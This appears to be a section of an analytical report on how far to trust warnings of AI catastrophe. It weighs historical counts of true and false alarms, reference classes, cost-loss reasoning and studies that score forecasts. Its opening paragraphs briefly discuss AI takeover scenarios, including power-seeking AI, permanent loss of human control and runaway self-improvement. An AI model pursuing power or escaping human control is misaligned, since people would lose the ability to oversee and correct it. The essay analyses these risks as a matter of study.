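But chlorine is much easier to predict than AI. A chlorine atom reacts the same way in a laboratory as in the stratosphere if the conditions are the same, and chemists can measure how fast. Researchers have no comparable law for how an AI system's goals follow from its training, or for whether what they see in today's systems will hold for far more capable ones. The ozone researchers could run their model 329 times because every reaction rate had a known range of error, but nobody can give such a range for the claim that an AI system "seeks power in harmful ways".

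The fifth row is the hardest to test. Whether people would lose control for good depends on what a superhuman system could do, how many such systems there were, and how well people and other AI systems defended themselves. Researchers can study parts of this, but they can't run a small, harmless takeover and scale up the result. At this step the argument is more like the grey goo warning than the ozone warning, because it depends on the powers of a machine that nobody has built yet. Some AI warnings also include a similar runaway process, in which each system designs a better one. Here too, the process could go very far, but only if each improvement makes the next one possible.

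Drexler could drop the grey goo accident scenario because no manufacturer had a use for free-roaming replicators. That reasoning doesn't apply as well to AI, because several of the largest companies in the world are trying to build highly capable AI systems that act on their own, and they already sell early versions. They might still choose a safer design, as Drexler expected manufacturers to do, but they would have to give up something customers want.

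An argument like the one that ruled out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere would be better still. It would assume the worst about everything unknown in AI and show that people would remain in control anyway. Nobody has done this for superintelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present, because the worst assumption about an unknown mind is very bad. The lack of such an argument doesn't show that the danger is real, but it does mean that most of what readers can learn soon will be about the earlier steps. Even excellent evidence on those steps can't make the warning more probable than the step about losing control. With Carlsmith's figures for the last two rows, the probability would be 38% if everything before them were certain.

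## Counts of true warnings and false alarms

To find out how often warnings come true, researchers have to collect many of them, including ones most people have forgotten, and sort the true from the false. Two studies have tried this with warnings about health and the environment. One found that 42% were false alarms, and the other accepted fewer than 5% as false.

### Mazur's 31 public alarms

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, published the first count in his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of technologies that had caused public controversy. The warnings were about such things as fluoridated water, DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Mazur chose old cases so that scientists would have had decades to find out who was right. He judged 18 of the warnings true and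 13 false.

This is a fairly good way to look for a base rate, because Lawless picked the cases for being controversial and did not yet know how many of them would turn out. But his book includes only warnings that caused a public row, which excludes the British factory inspector's few lines about asbestos in 1898 and thousands of other quiet warnings, true or false. The sample is also small. Even if the 31 were a random draw from all public alarms, the true share of false ones could easily be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%.

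Mazur also looked for early signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false alarms. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. According to a review of the book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation than if the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were no more or less likely to be true than those with routine coverage.

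The finding about hype is useful because many people treat excited headlines as a reason to disbelieve a warning. The finding about scientists is more doubtful than it looks, because Mazur relied on later scientific opinion to decide which warnings were true, and scientific institutions may be more willing to confirm alarms that came from scientific institutions. He also found these patterns by searching 31 cases, and nobody seems to have tested them on other cases.

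The most famous case is an exception to both of his rules. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made DDT notorious, was a writer with some scientific training who was not working at a research institution. Her warning wasn't isolated either, since it came soon after a true alarm about the drug thalidomide and a false one about weedkiller on cranberries.

An AI warning is hard to score. Many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were scientists at recognised institutions, but the statement was a single sentence, not a report of ordinary research like those Mazur's successful scientists had produced.

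### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

The second count began with a political argument about the precautionary principle, which holds that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting to prevent serious harm. Critics say the principle leads governments to regulate harmless things. To test this complaint, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for every case in which somebody claimed this had happened. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases.

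Nearly a third of the 88 came from one list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The review, written by critics of such scares, covers them from the 1959 cranberry scare to the 1989 panic over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

Hansen and his colleagues called a case a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They checked each case first against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, and then journal articles. They usually rejected the claim of a false alarm if the experts disagreed and nobody could explain why.

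Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published an updated account in 2013 with a verdict on every case. The verdicts add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | Scientists found harm |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours | Too little evidence of safety |
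| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism | No government acted |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | Critics of the alarm had ignored other hazards, such as waste |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in bacon | They may help cause cancer, but they prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin | Passed both tests |

The false alarms were about saccharin, swine flu, the safety of irradiated food for consumers, and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, so the United States required a warning label from 1977, but most scientists now think that people do not react as the rats did. The corn blight warning was only partly a false alarm, because the disease did come back in 1971 as the US Department of Agriculture expected. It did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

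A "real risk" in this table may have been less severe than people feared. Some critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. An American government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had harmed certain very sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude, but that most forests were not known to have suffered. Hansen and Tickner reasonably count this as a real risk, but the table does not show that anyone who had expected acid rain to kill forests across the country would have been wrong.

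### The epidemic that never returned

The swine flu warning is the most instructive of the four false positives. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

Officials had several reasons to fear an epidemic. New strains usually appeared in small numbers at the end of one flu season and came back in force the next, and no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic following. One theory held that dangerous strains return after sixty or seventy years. Another held that epidemics come every eleven years, and the last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968. (People took this to mean that one was due in 1977, though eleven years after 1968 is 1979.)

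In March a committee of the Center for Disease Control met to consider a vaccine. One member suggested making and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director and a few others apparently discussed this during a break and decided that distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. Later that month a panel of experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

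Reassuring evidence arrived before the vaccinations began. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Six volunteers is a very small sample, but these were direct tests of this virus, while the theories of epidemic cycles relied on a handful of past epidemics. The programme's scientists knew of the British results and went ahead.

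The programme vaccinated about 40 million people. While it was under way, doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The disease had struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

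Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight it is not obvious that vaccinating everybody was the wrong decision. This seems right about making the vaccine, but less right about giving it to people before anyone outside Fort Dix was known to be ill. A decision can be sensible even if the alarm that prompted it is false.

### Why the two counts disagree

Mazur's 42% and Hansen's 5% (4 out of 88) measure different things. Mazur started from warnings, while Hansen and his colleagues started from accusations that a warning had been false and calculated the share that met a strict definition of a false alarm. Their result shows that people who complain about health scares are often wrong, since 28 of the alleged non-problems turned out to be real, but it doesn't show that 95% of warnings are true.

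Their definition also leaves out false alarms on which no government acted. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Frightened parents stopped vaccinating their children. Large studies found no link, and most of the original authors withdrew the claim in 2004. Health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine, so this false alarm is not one of the four. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of overregulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are true would need to include it.

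The undecided cases affect the result even more. Mazur gave every warning a verdict, while Hansen and Tickner left 32 of theirs open. If we set aside the 13 disputes about trade-offs and narrow definitions and count all 11 unregulated alarms as false, 15 of the 43 settled cases are false, or 35%, which is not far from Mazur's figure. This slightly overstates the false alarms, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The false share would drop to 20% if all 32 undecided risks proved real and rise to 63% if none did.

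The two projects even reached different conclusions about the same warnings. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false alarms in their table to Mazur's book, and they accepted none of them as false alarms. They called mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate real risks, for example, and left the cranberry scare undecided more than fifty years after it happened.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) criticised Hansen and his colleagues for labelling very uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. He argued that they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. For dioxin, they counted an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real. Cox argued that such criteria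 could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

Hansen and his colleagues replied in the same issue. In the 2013 update, Hansen and Tickner accept that their judgments are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. But they are confident that many alleged false positives were wrongly labelled and that few genuine ones appear in the literature.

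Cox's criticism weakens the count of 28 real risks more than the count of four false alarms. If he is right about a case, it may only move from "real" to "undecided", which would not change the number of proven false alarms. The bigger problem is that it is hard to prove a risk is absent. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If a warning counts as a false alarm only when scientists can give that kind of assurance, there will never be many false alarms.

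Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that governments failed to act on. However, they did not count false negatives. The case histories that make false negatives seem so common come largely from the same European project as the asbestos and leaded petrol studies, and its editors chose most of them because governments had acted too late. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* counts only five of the project's 34 case studies as describing precautionary action. The agency invited industry to suggest false positives for the first volume and no suitable examples emerged, but this is weak evidence that there were none.

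### Why neither figure is a base rate for AI

The main objection to using 58%, the share of warnings counted as true, as the starting probability for a warning about AI is that these studies used a very weak standard for "true". Mazur asked whether a threat to health was real, and a warning about acid rain could be true without many forests dying. By that standard, "AI will harm people" is already true, since criminals use AI for fraud. This report is about warnings of an AI takeover or the death of everyone, and no case on either list was nearly so large.

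The lists also include many chemicals, medicines and foods that people were already using. Researchers could test these by feeding them to rats or by comparing people who had been exposed with people who hadn't, but nobody can test a superintelligence in either of these ways. The studies also give no information on how precise the warnings were. A vague warning can come true in more ways, so a count that mixes vague and specific warnings isn't a fair starting point for judging either kind.

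More generally, Mazur's 31 cases show that public alarms have been neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong. They therefore don't support believing or dismissing an AI warning just because it is an alarm.

### People have always predicted doom

Many sceptics would use a different list. They say people have predicted the end of civilisation for generations, and civilisation is still here. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about the history of industry, makes a strong case for this in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*.

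Landau-Taylor starts after the First World War, when writers and politicians began to fear that new weapons would destroy civilisation. In a debate in 1932, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin spoke of the time "when the next war comes, and European civilisation is wiped out". The Second World War did not wipe out European civilisation. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, it killed around 7% of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

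After 1945 the predictions became more specific. In 1950 Leo Szilard, the physicist whom Yudkowsky and Soares admire for foreseeing the atomic bomb, popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb that would leave deadly radiation for years. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor says the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. In the 1980s people feared that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter".

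The best example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because the world could no longer feed its population. That decade had serious famines, but nothing on that scale, and farmers now feed more than twice as many people as in 1968. Ehrlich gave a date, so anyone could see by 1980 that he had been wrong. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a similar case about minerals and pollution, though Landau-Taylor notes that its authors were careful to call it a model.

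In his view, these stories follow a pattern. Some thinkers work out, often correctly, that a process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Others vividly describe this happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, the public gets bored. The most careful authors speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody publicly proves them wrong.

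This is a good argument for ignoring a warning's popularity. If stories of doom spread easily whether or not the danger is real, a story's spread is weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the argument doesn't make the danger less probable than it seemed before the story spread, and Landau-Taylor doesn't claim it does. He says we should evaluate each prediction on its technical merits, and he agrees with the interwar writers that technology becomes more destructive over time.

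Some items should also be removed from his list of failures. Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would happen after a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. He points out that smoke from the 1991 Kuwaiti oil fires and the 2017 Canadian wildfires did not behave as the models suggested, which is evidence against the theory, but much less direct than a war would provide. He also counts pollution as a failed apocalypse, even though he explains that wealthy countries prevented it with filters, treatment plants and new laws in the 1970s. When people take a warning seriously and fix the problem, the warning looks false afterwards.

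In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader complained that people remember the ozone layer and the Y2K bug as embarrassing mistakes by experts. The ozone warning was true, but Y2K is harder to classify. Another reader had expected serious damage because about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and was still unsure why so little went wrong. Someone suggested that these businesses mostly used standard software that its makers had already fixed. If so, the warning was sound, but people underestimated how easily a few companies could solve the problem for everybody.

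### Coffee, halibut and biased samples

Scott Alexander wrote his "coffeepocalypse" essay on Astral Codex Ten in reply to a cruder version of the argument. Someone had argued online that AI would be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander compares this to saying that AI must be a kind of fish because a foolish person once denied that halibut were fish.

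Alexander's main reply is that there are examples of both needless panics and ignored dangers. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, an addictive painkiller. Anyone who wants to use "most panics are about nothing" as a rule therefore has to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this, and perhaps nobody could. Mazur had started such a count twenty years earlier, but his result of 18 to 13 somewhat supports Alexander, because it gives neither side a useful rule.

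Alexander also explains when an example should change anyone's mind. Finding a groundless fear after searching for one shows only that at least one has existed, which everybody already knew. A case drawn at random from everything people have ever worried about would be a little evidence. He applies the same test to a story from his own side, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to tell, about how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a lesson in humility, but he concedes that it is hard to see why it is better than the one about coffee.

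(The coffee example fails even on its own terms. Kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did plot revolutions in them.)

This refutes the argument from one example. It works less well against Landau-Taylor, who gives a series of examples and explains why false alarms would be so common. As counterexamples, Alexander says that prophecies of mass death have come true, and cites the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One reader knew someone who would object that nobody predicted any of these long in advance. A list of disasters is not a list of true warnings, and if most disasters come without warning, it is little help in judging how far to trust the warnings we do get.

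### How the choice of class changes the answer

Every one of these arguments depends on the choice of reference class, which can matter more than any evidence that comes afterwards.

If none of the cases in a class came true, the base rate is zero, but the next one could still come true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction. After n failures and no successes, someone who began with no opinion should give the next case a probability of 1/(n + 2). The last column of the table below shows each starting probability after an early sign of trouble with a likelihood ratio of 3.

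| Reference class | Record | Starting probability | After the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health warnings, 1948–1971 | 18 of 31 true | 58% | 81% |
| Warnings from theory (CFCs, burning air, escaped bacteria) | 1 of 3 true | 33% | 60% |
| Predicted ends of civilisation, in two groups (war and industry) | 0 of 2 | 25% | 50% |
| The same predictions, counted as six (air war, fallout, nuclear winter, famine, shortages, pollution) | 0 of 6 | 13% | 30% |
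| A hundred predictions of the end of the world, religious ones included | 0 of 100 | 1% | 3% |

The third and fourth rows contain the same history. The probability halves only because one reader counts nuclear war as a single fear and another counts fallout and nuclear winter separately. None of these percentages deserves to be taken very seriously, and the last three have the further problem that only survivors can compile such a list.

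People who warn about AI tend to prefer a different reference class, cases in which a much more capable species arrives among less capable ones. The arrival of humans went badly for most other large animals, so this class gives a high estimate of the risk. But the cases differ because people design, train and sell AI systems, and those animals had no such role in the arrival of humans.

No choice of reference class is neutral, but some are more defensible than others. A class should share the features that affect whether a warning comes true, such as whether the author had tested the steps of the argument and whether the danger depends on something that doesn't exist yet. Religious prophecies and warnings about food additives share hardly any of these features with a technical argument about AI. Warnings made from theory are probably the closest match, but so few have been studied well that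 one more case could change the proportion that came true by a lot. The result is a wide range of starting probabilities, which are low enough that AI warnings need evidence of their own but not so low that such evidence couldn't matter.

### Why a good alarm is often wrong

A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but most people keep it, because a needless trip to the kitchen costs much less than a fire. The same reasoning gives a rule for when to act on any warning. Let p be the probability of the harm, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid. Acting costs C for certain, and doing nothing costs p × L on average, so acting pays when

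p > C / L

If a loss would be 50 times the cost of preventing it, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 2%. Suppose an alarm sounds 100 times, each time with a 4% chance that the danger is real, and that acting costs $1 and prevents a $50 loss if it is. Acting every time costs $100, while ignoring the alarm every time costs about $200, because about four of the dangers will be real. Acting on the alarm is therefore worthwhile even though it is false about 96 times in 100.

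This was roughly the position with swine flu. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, or 52 times what Ford requested. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, vaccination would have been worth the money even if the probability of a pandemic was only 2%. The rule is easy to misuse, though, because L is only the loss that the action would avoid. The programme reached a fifth of the population. If it had prevented just a fifth of the loss, the necessary probability would have been nearly 10%, before counting the people the vaccine harmed.

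Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies a more general version of the rule to AI. It comes from signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy signal is strong enough to act on. When acting prevents the whole loss, his formula comes to this:

likelihood ratio needed = (odds against the harm) × C / (L − C)

The loss in this example is again 50 times the cost of acting. If the harm has a base rate of one in 1,000, the odds against it are 999 to 1, and the evidence must be about 20 times as probable when the danger is real as when it is not to justify acting. If the base rate is one in 10, the odds against it are 9 to 1 and the ratio needed is 0.18, so acting is worthwhile unless there is fairly strong evidence that the danger is not real.

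Kaivanto adds a middle zone in which the best policy is to wait and keep watching. The committee member who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine argued for something similar. But using the formula requires estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be, and Kaivanto thinks nobody can credibly do this for general-purpose AI models because people use them for so many things. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying what information is needed than for deciding what to do.

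False alarms also do harm, which belongs in C. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the researcher Katharina Hembach-Stunden says much research hints that people become more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) describes how the US National Weather Service tried to deal with this reluctance before Hurricane Sandy by asking residents who thought the storm "over-hyped and exaggerated" to err on the side of caution.

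People can also obey a warning when they shouldn't. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, judge a product warning by adding up its effects on four groups: people who rightly stop using the product, people who wrongly stop, people who should stop but carry on and worry, and people who rightly carry on but now worry. Only the first group gains. In their example of wrongly stopping, a person hears about mercury in some seafood and gives up all fish, losing the benefits of eating it. A general halt to AI would likewise stop useful medical research as well as dangerous work.

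A long record of false alarms doesn't prove that the person raising them is a bad judge, because that person may have a low threshold for giving warnings. Measuring skill would also require counting the dangers that came without a warning and the harmless things that nobody warned about. Neither Mazur nor Hansen's group did this.

This defence weakens each alarm as evidence, which people who use it don't always notice. If somebody sounds the alarm at 2%, hearing it is a reason to believe little more than that the probability is at least 2%. Someone who excuses past false alarms by saying they were always unlikely to come true can't expect listeners to treat the next one as likely.

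### When the loss is vast

The cost-loss rule also creates a problem with warnings of extinction. If the loss is a billion times the cost of acting, the rule favours acting at any probability above one in a billion. Anyone could then demand almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster, and its credibility would hardly matter. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the reward until your expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

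Alexander concedes in the coffee essay that reasoning about small chances of huge disasters becomes "Pascalian" at the extreme, and says that nobody has a good theory of where the extreme begins. Kaivanto's answer is to reject the strongest forms of the precautionary principle. One of these would forbid an activity until scientists show that the harm will not occur, which is more proof than any criminal court requires. He argues that such rules treat some values as so important that no finite benefit could outweigh them. This explains why the cost-loss rule can't accommodate such rules, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that no finite benefit could outweigh human survival.

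A more practical reply is that acting can also have a tiny chance of causing vast harm. For example, a ban on advanced AI might prevent people from stopping a pandemic or an asteroid that would have killed everyone. If one-in-a-billion chances count in favor of acting, they also count against it, and nobody can estimate them well enough to say which is larger, so the rule can't justify any particular choice at these probabilities.

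The Pascalian objection doesn't apply to a warning that deserves a probability of several per cent. People insure their houses against much smaller risks than the 15% over three years that Christiano estimates. But a reader first has to decide whether the estimate deserves any trust, and the size of the predicted disaster is no guide to that.

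## Studies that score vaguely worded forecasts

One way to judge an author's warning is to check how their earlier predictions turned out. Many people who warn about AI have made predictions using words such as "could" and "likely", which have to be turned into numbers before anyone can score the predictions. Researchers have developed a way to do this, mostly for intelligence reports. It works fairly well, but only for claims whose outcomes are already known.

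### What people take the words to mean

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planning head, who, like his staff, had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

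Kent tried to fix the problem with a table. "Almost certain" would mean 93% (give or take 6 points), "probable" 75% (give or take 12), and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. He wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to forbid phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and he dropped the idea of printing the table in every estimate.

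In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this expected readers to understand it as rather poor odds, but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a proper survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They assigned a percentage to each of 41 expressions, and Wark counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70% of them chose a figure within 10 points of the most popular one. These are some of the analysts' answers:

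| Expression | Most popular figure | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% | 91% |
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Expect | 80% | 64% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

People agree fairly well about what strong words mean and much less about weak ones. They appear to agree on "may", but probably only because Wark recorded each range as its midpoint. Someone who thought "may" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%.

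Respondents were no more consistent in how they interpreted words for time. About a third took "next few years" to mean two to five years, but others put the upper limit at three or four.

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1983 experiment in which people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. When Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people what probability "real possibility" meant, most answers lay between about 20% and 80%, the same range that Kent had found among his colleagues.

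By these standards, the "will" in Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is very clear, and Turing's "expect" is vaguer. The "risk" in the 2023 statement on extinction is closer to what Kent wanted "possible" to mean.

### How to score a forecast that has no number

Lehner and his colleagues wanted to measure the accuracy of forecasts as people actually publish them. Their method has four steps:

1. Someone goes through a document and lists every event it forecasts, keeping the original wording however vague it is. Forecasts that depend on some other event are left out.
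2. Several readers each write down the probability that they think the document gives to each event, whatever they believe themselves. The researchers average these figures to get an inferred probability. If the document has no time limit, the researchers choose one.
3. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the probabilities, research whether each event happened. They can answer that they don't know.
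4. The researchers compare the inferred probabilities with the outcomes, just as they would for a weather forecaster.

Here is how this went for some forecasts in an American intelligence estimate on Iraq, which the researchers scored for January 2007 to mid-2009:

| Event | Readers' figures | Average | Did it happen? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | Yes; don't know | 0.12 |
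| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | No; don't know | 0.83 |
| Syria gives a safe haven to Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | Yes; yes | 0.15 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | Yes; no | Not scored |

The full study covered 237 events and 14 documents, most of them from the private intelligence company Stratfor. Three readers went through all of them. The correlation between their figures was about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though one reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%. When two people both judged whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. The researchers could determine whether 187 of the events had happened and dropped the other 50.

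The average inferred probability was 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't. The average error was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for someone who answered 50% every time.

The documents did much better on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Readers inferred a probability of around 90% for 51 events, and 41 of them (80%) happened. Across all the events, the gap between the inferred probability and the share that happened averaged 11 percentage points.

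Lehner and his colleagues attribute the difference to what the report writers chose to forecast. Intelligence reports are short, so writers leave out whatever is obvious, and they prefer to describe things that will probably happen. As a result, 61% of the forecasts fell between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 75% every time would have an average error of 0.375. This explanation seems right, and it means that a high error can reflect difficult questions as much as bad forecasting.

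The second step, in which the researchers supplied a time limit if a document had no clear one, is the weak point for undated warnings. Supplying a limit is reasonable for a report on Iraq that obviously concerned the next few years, but no limit is equally obvious for "AI may one day escape human control". A researcher who chose five years would probably score the warning as wrong, and one who chose five hundred could not score it at all.

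### Analysts who supplied their own numbers

Most researchers now use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome removes a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that something is 75% likely. With unsquared errors, like those in Lehner's study, saying 75% would give an average error of 0.375, while saying 100% would give only 0.25. With squared errors, saying 75% would average 0.19 and saying 100% would average 0.25, so the forecaster would score better by giving the honest answer.

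Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit. The analysts attached numbers to most of their forecasts, though only in the internal versions of their reports, so Mandel and Barnes did not have to guess what the words meant. A typical forecast said it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

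The average Brier score for 1,514 forecasts was 0.074, which is very good. Mandel and Barnes break it into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

An analyst who always gave the overall frequency of such events as the probability would have scored 0.240. These analysts reduced this by 0.182 by giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. Their calibration was imperfect, mainly because they were too cautious, and this added 0.016. Mandel and Barnes found that changing each 75% to 90% and each 90% to 100%, with similar changes at the low end, would have made the probabilities considerably more accurate.

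The documents in Lehner's study scored 0.018 on the same calibration index, almost as good as the Canadians' 0.016. This suggests that the inferred-probability method, in which several readers translate the words into probabilities, adds little error on average. But the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different forecasts.

The Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes left out are more like AI warnings than the ones they scored. About 16% of the unit's unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words like "could" or "might", which the analysts thought too imprecise to translate. Of the forecasts with numbers, 20% had unclear outcomes, usually because the forecast itself was unclear. When Mandel and Barnes put the "could" and "might" forecasts back in at 50%, the average score rose only to 0.097, because the rest of the record was good enough to keep it low.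 A forecast at 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the exercise can't show whether the "could" and "might" forecasts were any good.

Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts for *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study that relied on the forecasts' wording, but could code only 2,013 of them. The coded forecasts were again well calibrated but too cautious.

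Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the Canadian result offers much evidence about harder questions. Of the forecasts, 59% looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. More than half earned a nearly perfect score, which suggests that many were easy. Experts classed 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but only after the answers were known, and Tetlock and Mellers ask "Harder than what?" Weather forecasters can get a good score much more easily in Phoenix, where the weather hardly changes, than in St Louis. Political experts did far worse in Tetlock's earlier study, which often covered events five or more years away.

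A question about AI takeover is much more like those long-range questions than like a six-month forecast about a border dispute. Researchers have since run tournaments in which forecasters put numbers on AI risk directly, so no one has to translate vague words into numbers, but scoring the forecasts still requires waiting for an outcome.

### Grading the futurists

Writers who tried to predict technology several decades ahead are a closer precedent for people who worry about AI in the coming decades. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so that he could not be accused of picking people for being right. Arb graded only predictions from their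 nonfiction.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous ones | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

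In 1964 Asimov correctly said that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky finds it impressive that Asimov got about half of such predictions right, though he calls Heinlein's record really bad.

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave each one the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. That is a sensible way to score several hundred predictions, but if the assumed horizon is too short, a prediction that comes true later can be marked false. Among the difficult, dated predictions about technology, Asimov got 5 out of 6 right, Clarke 6 out of 11 and Heinlein 0 out of 1, but these are too few to show much about any of the three.

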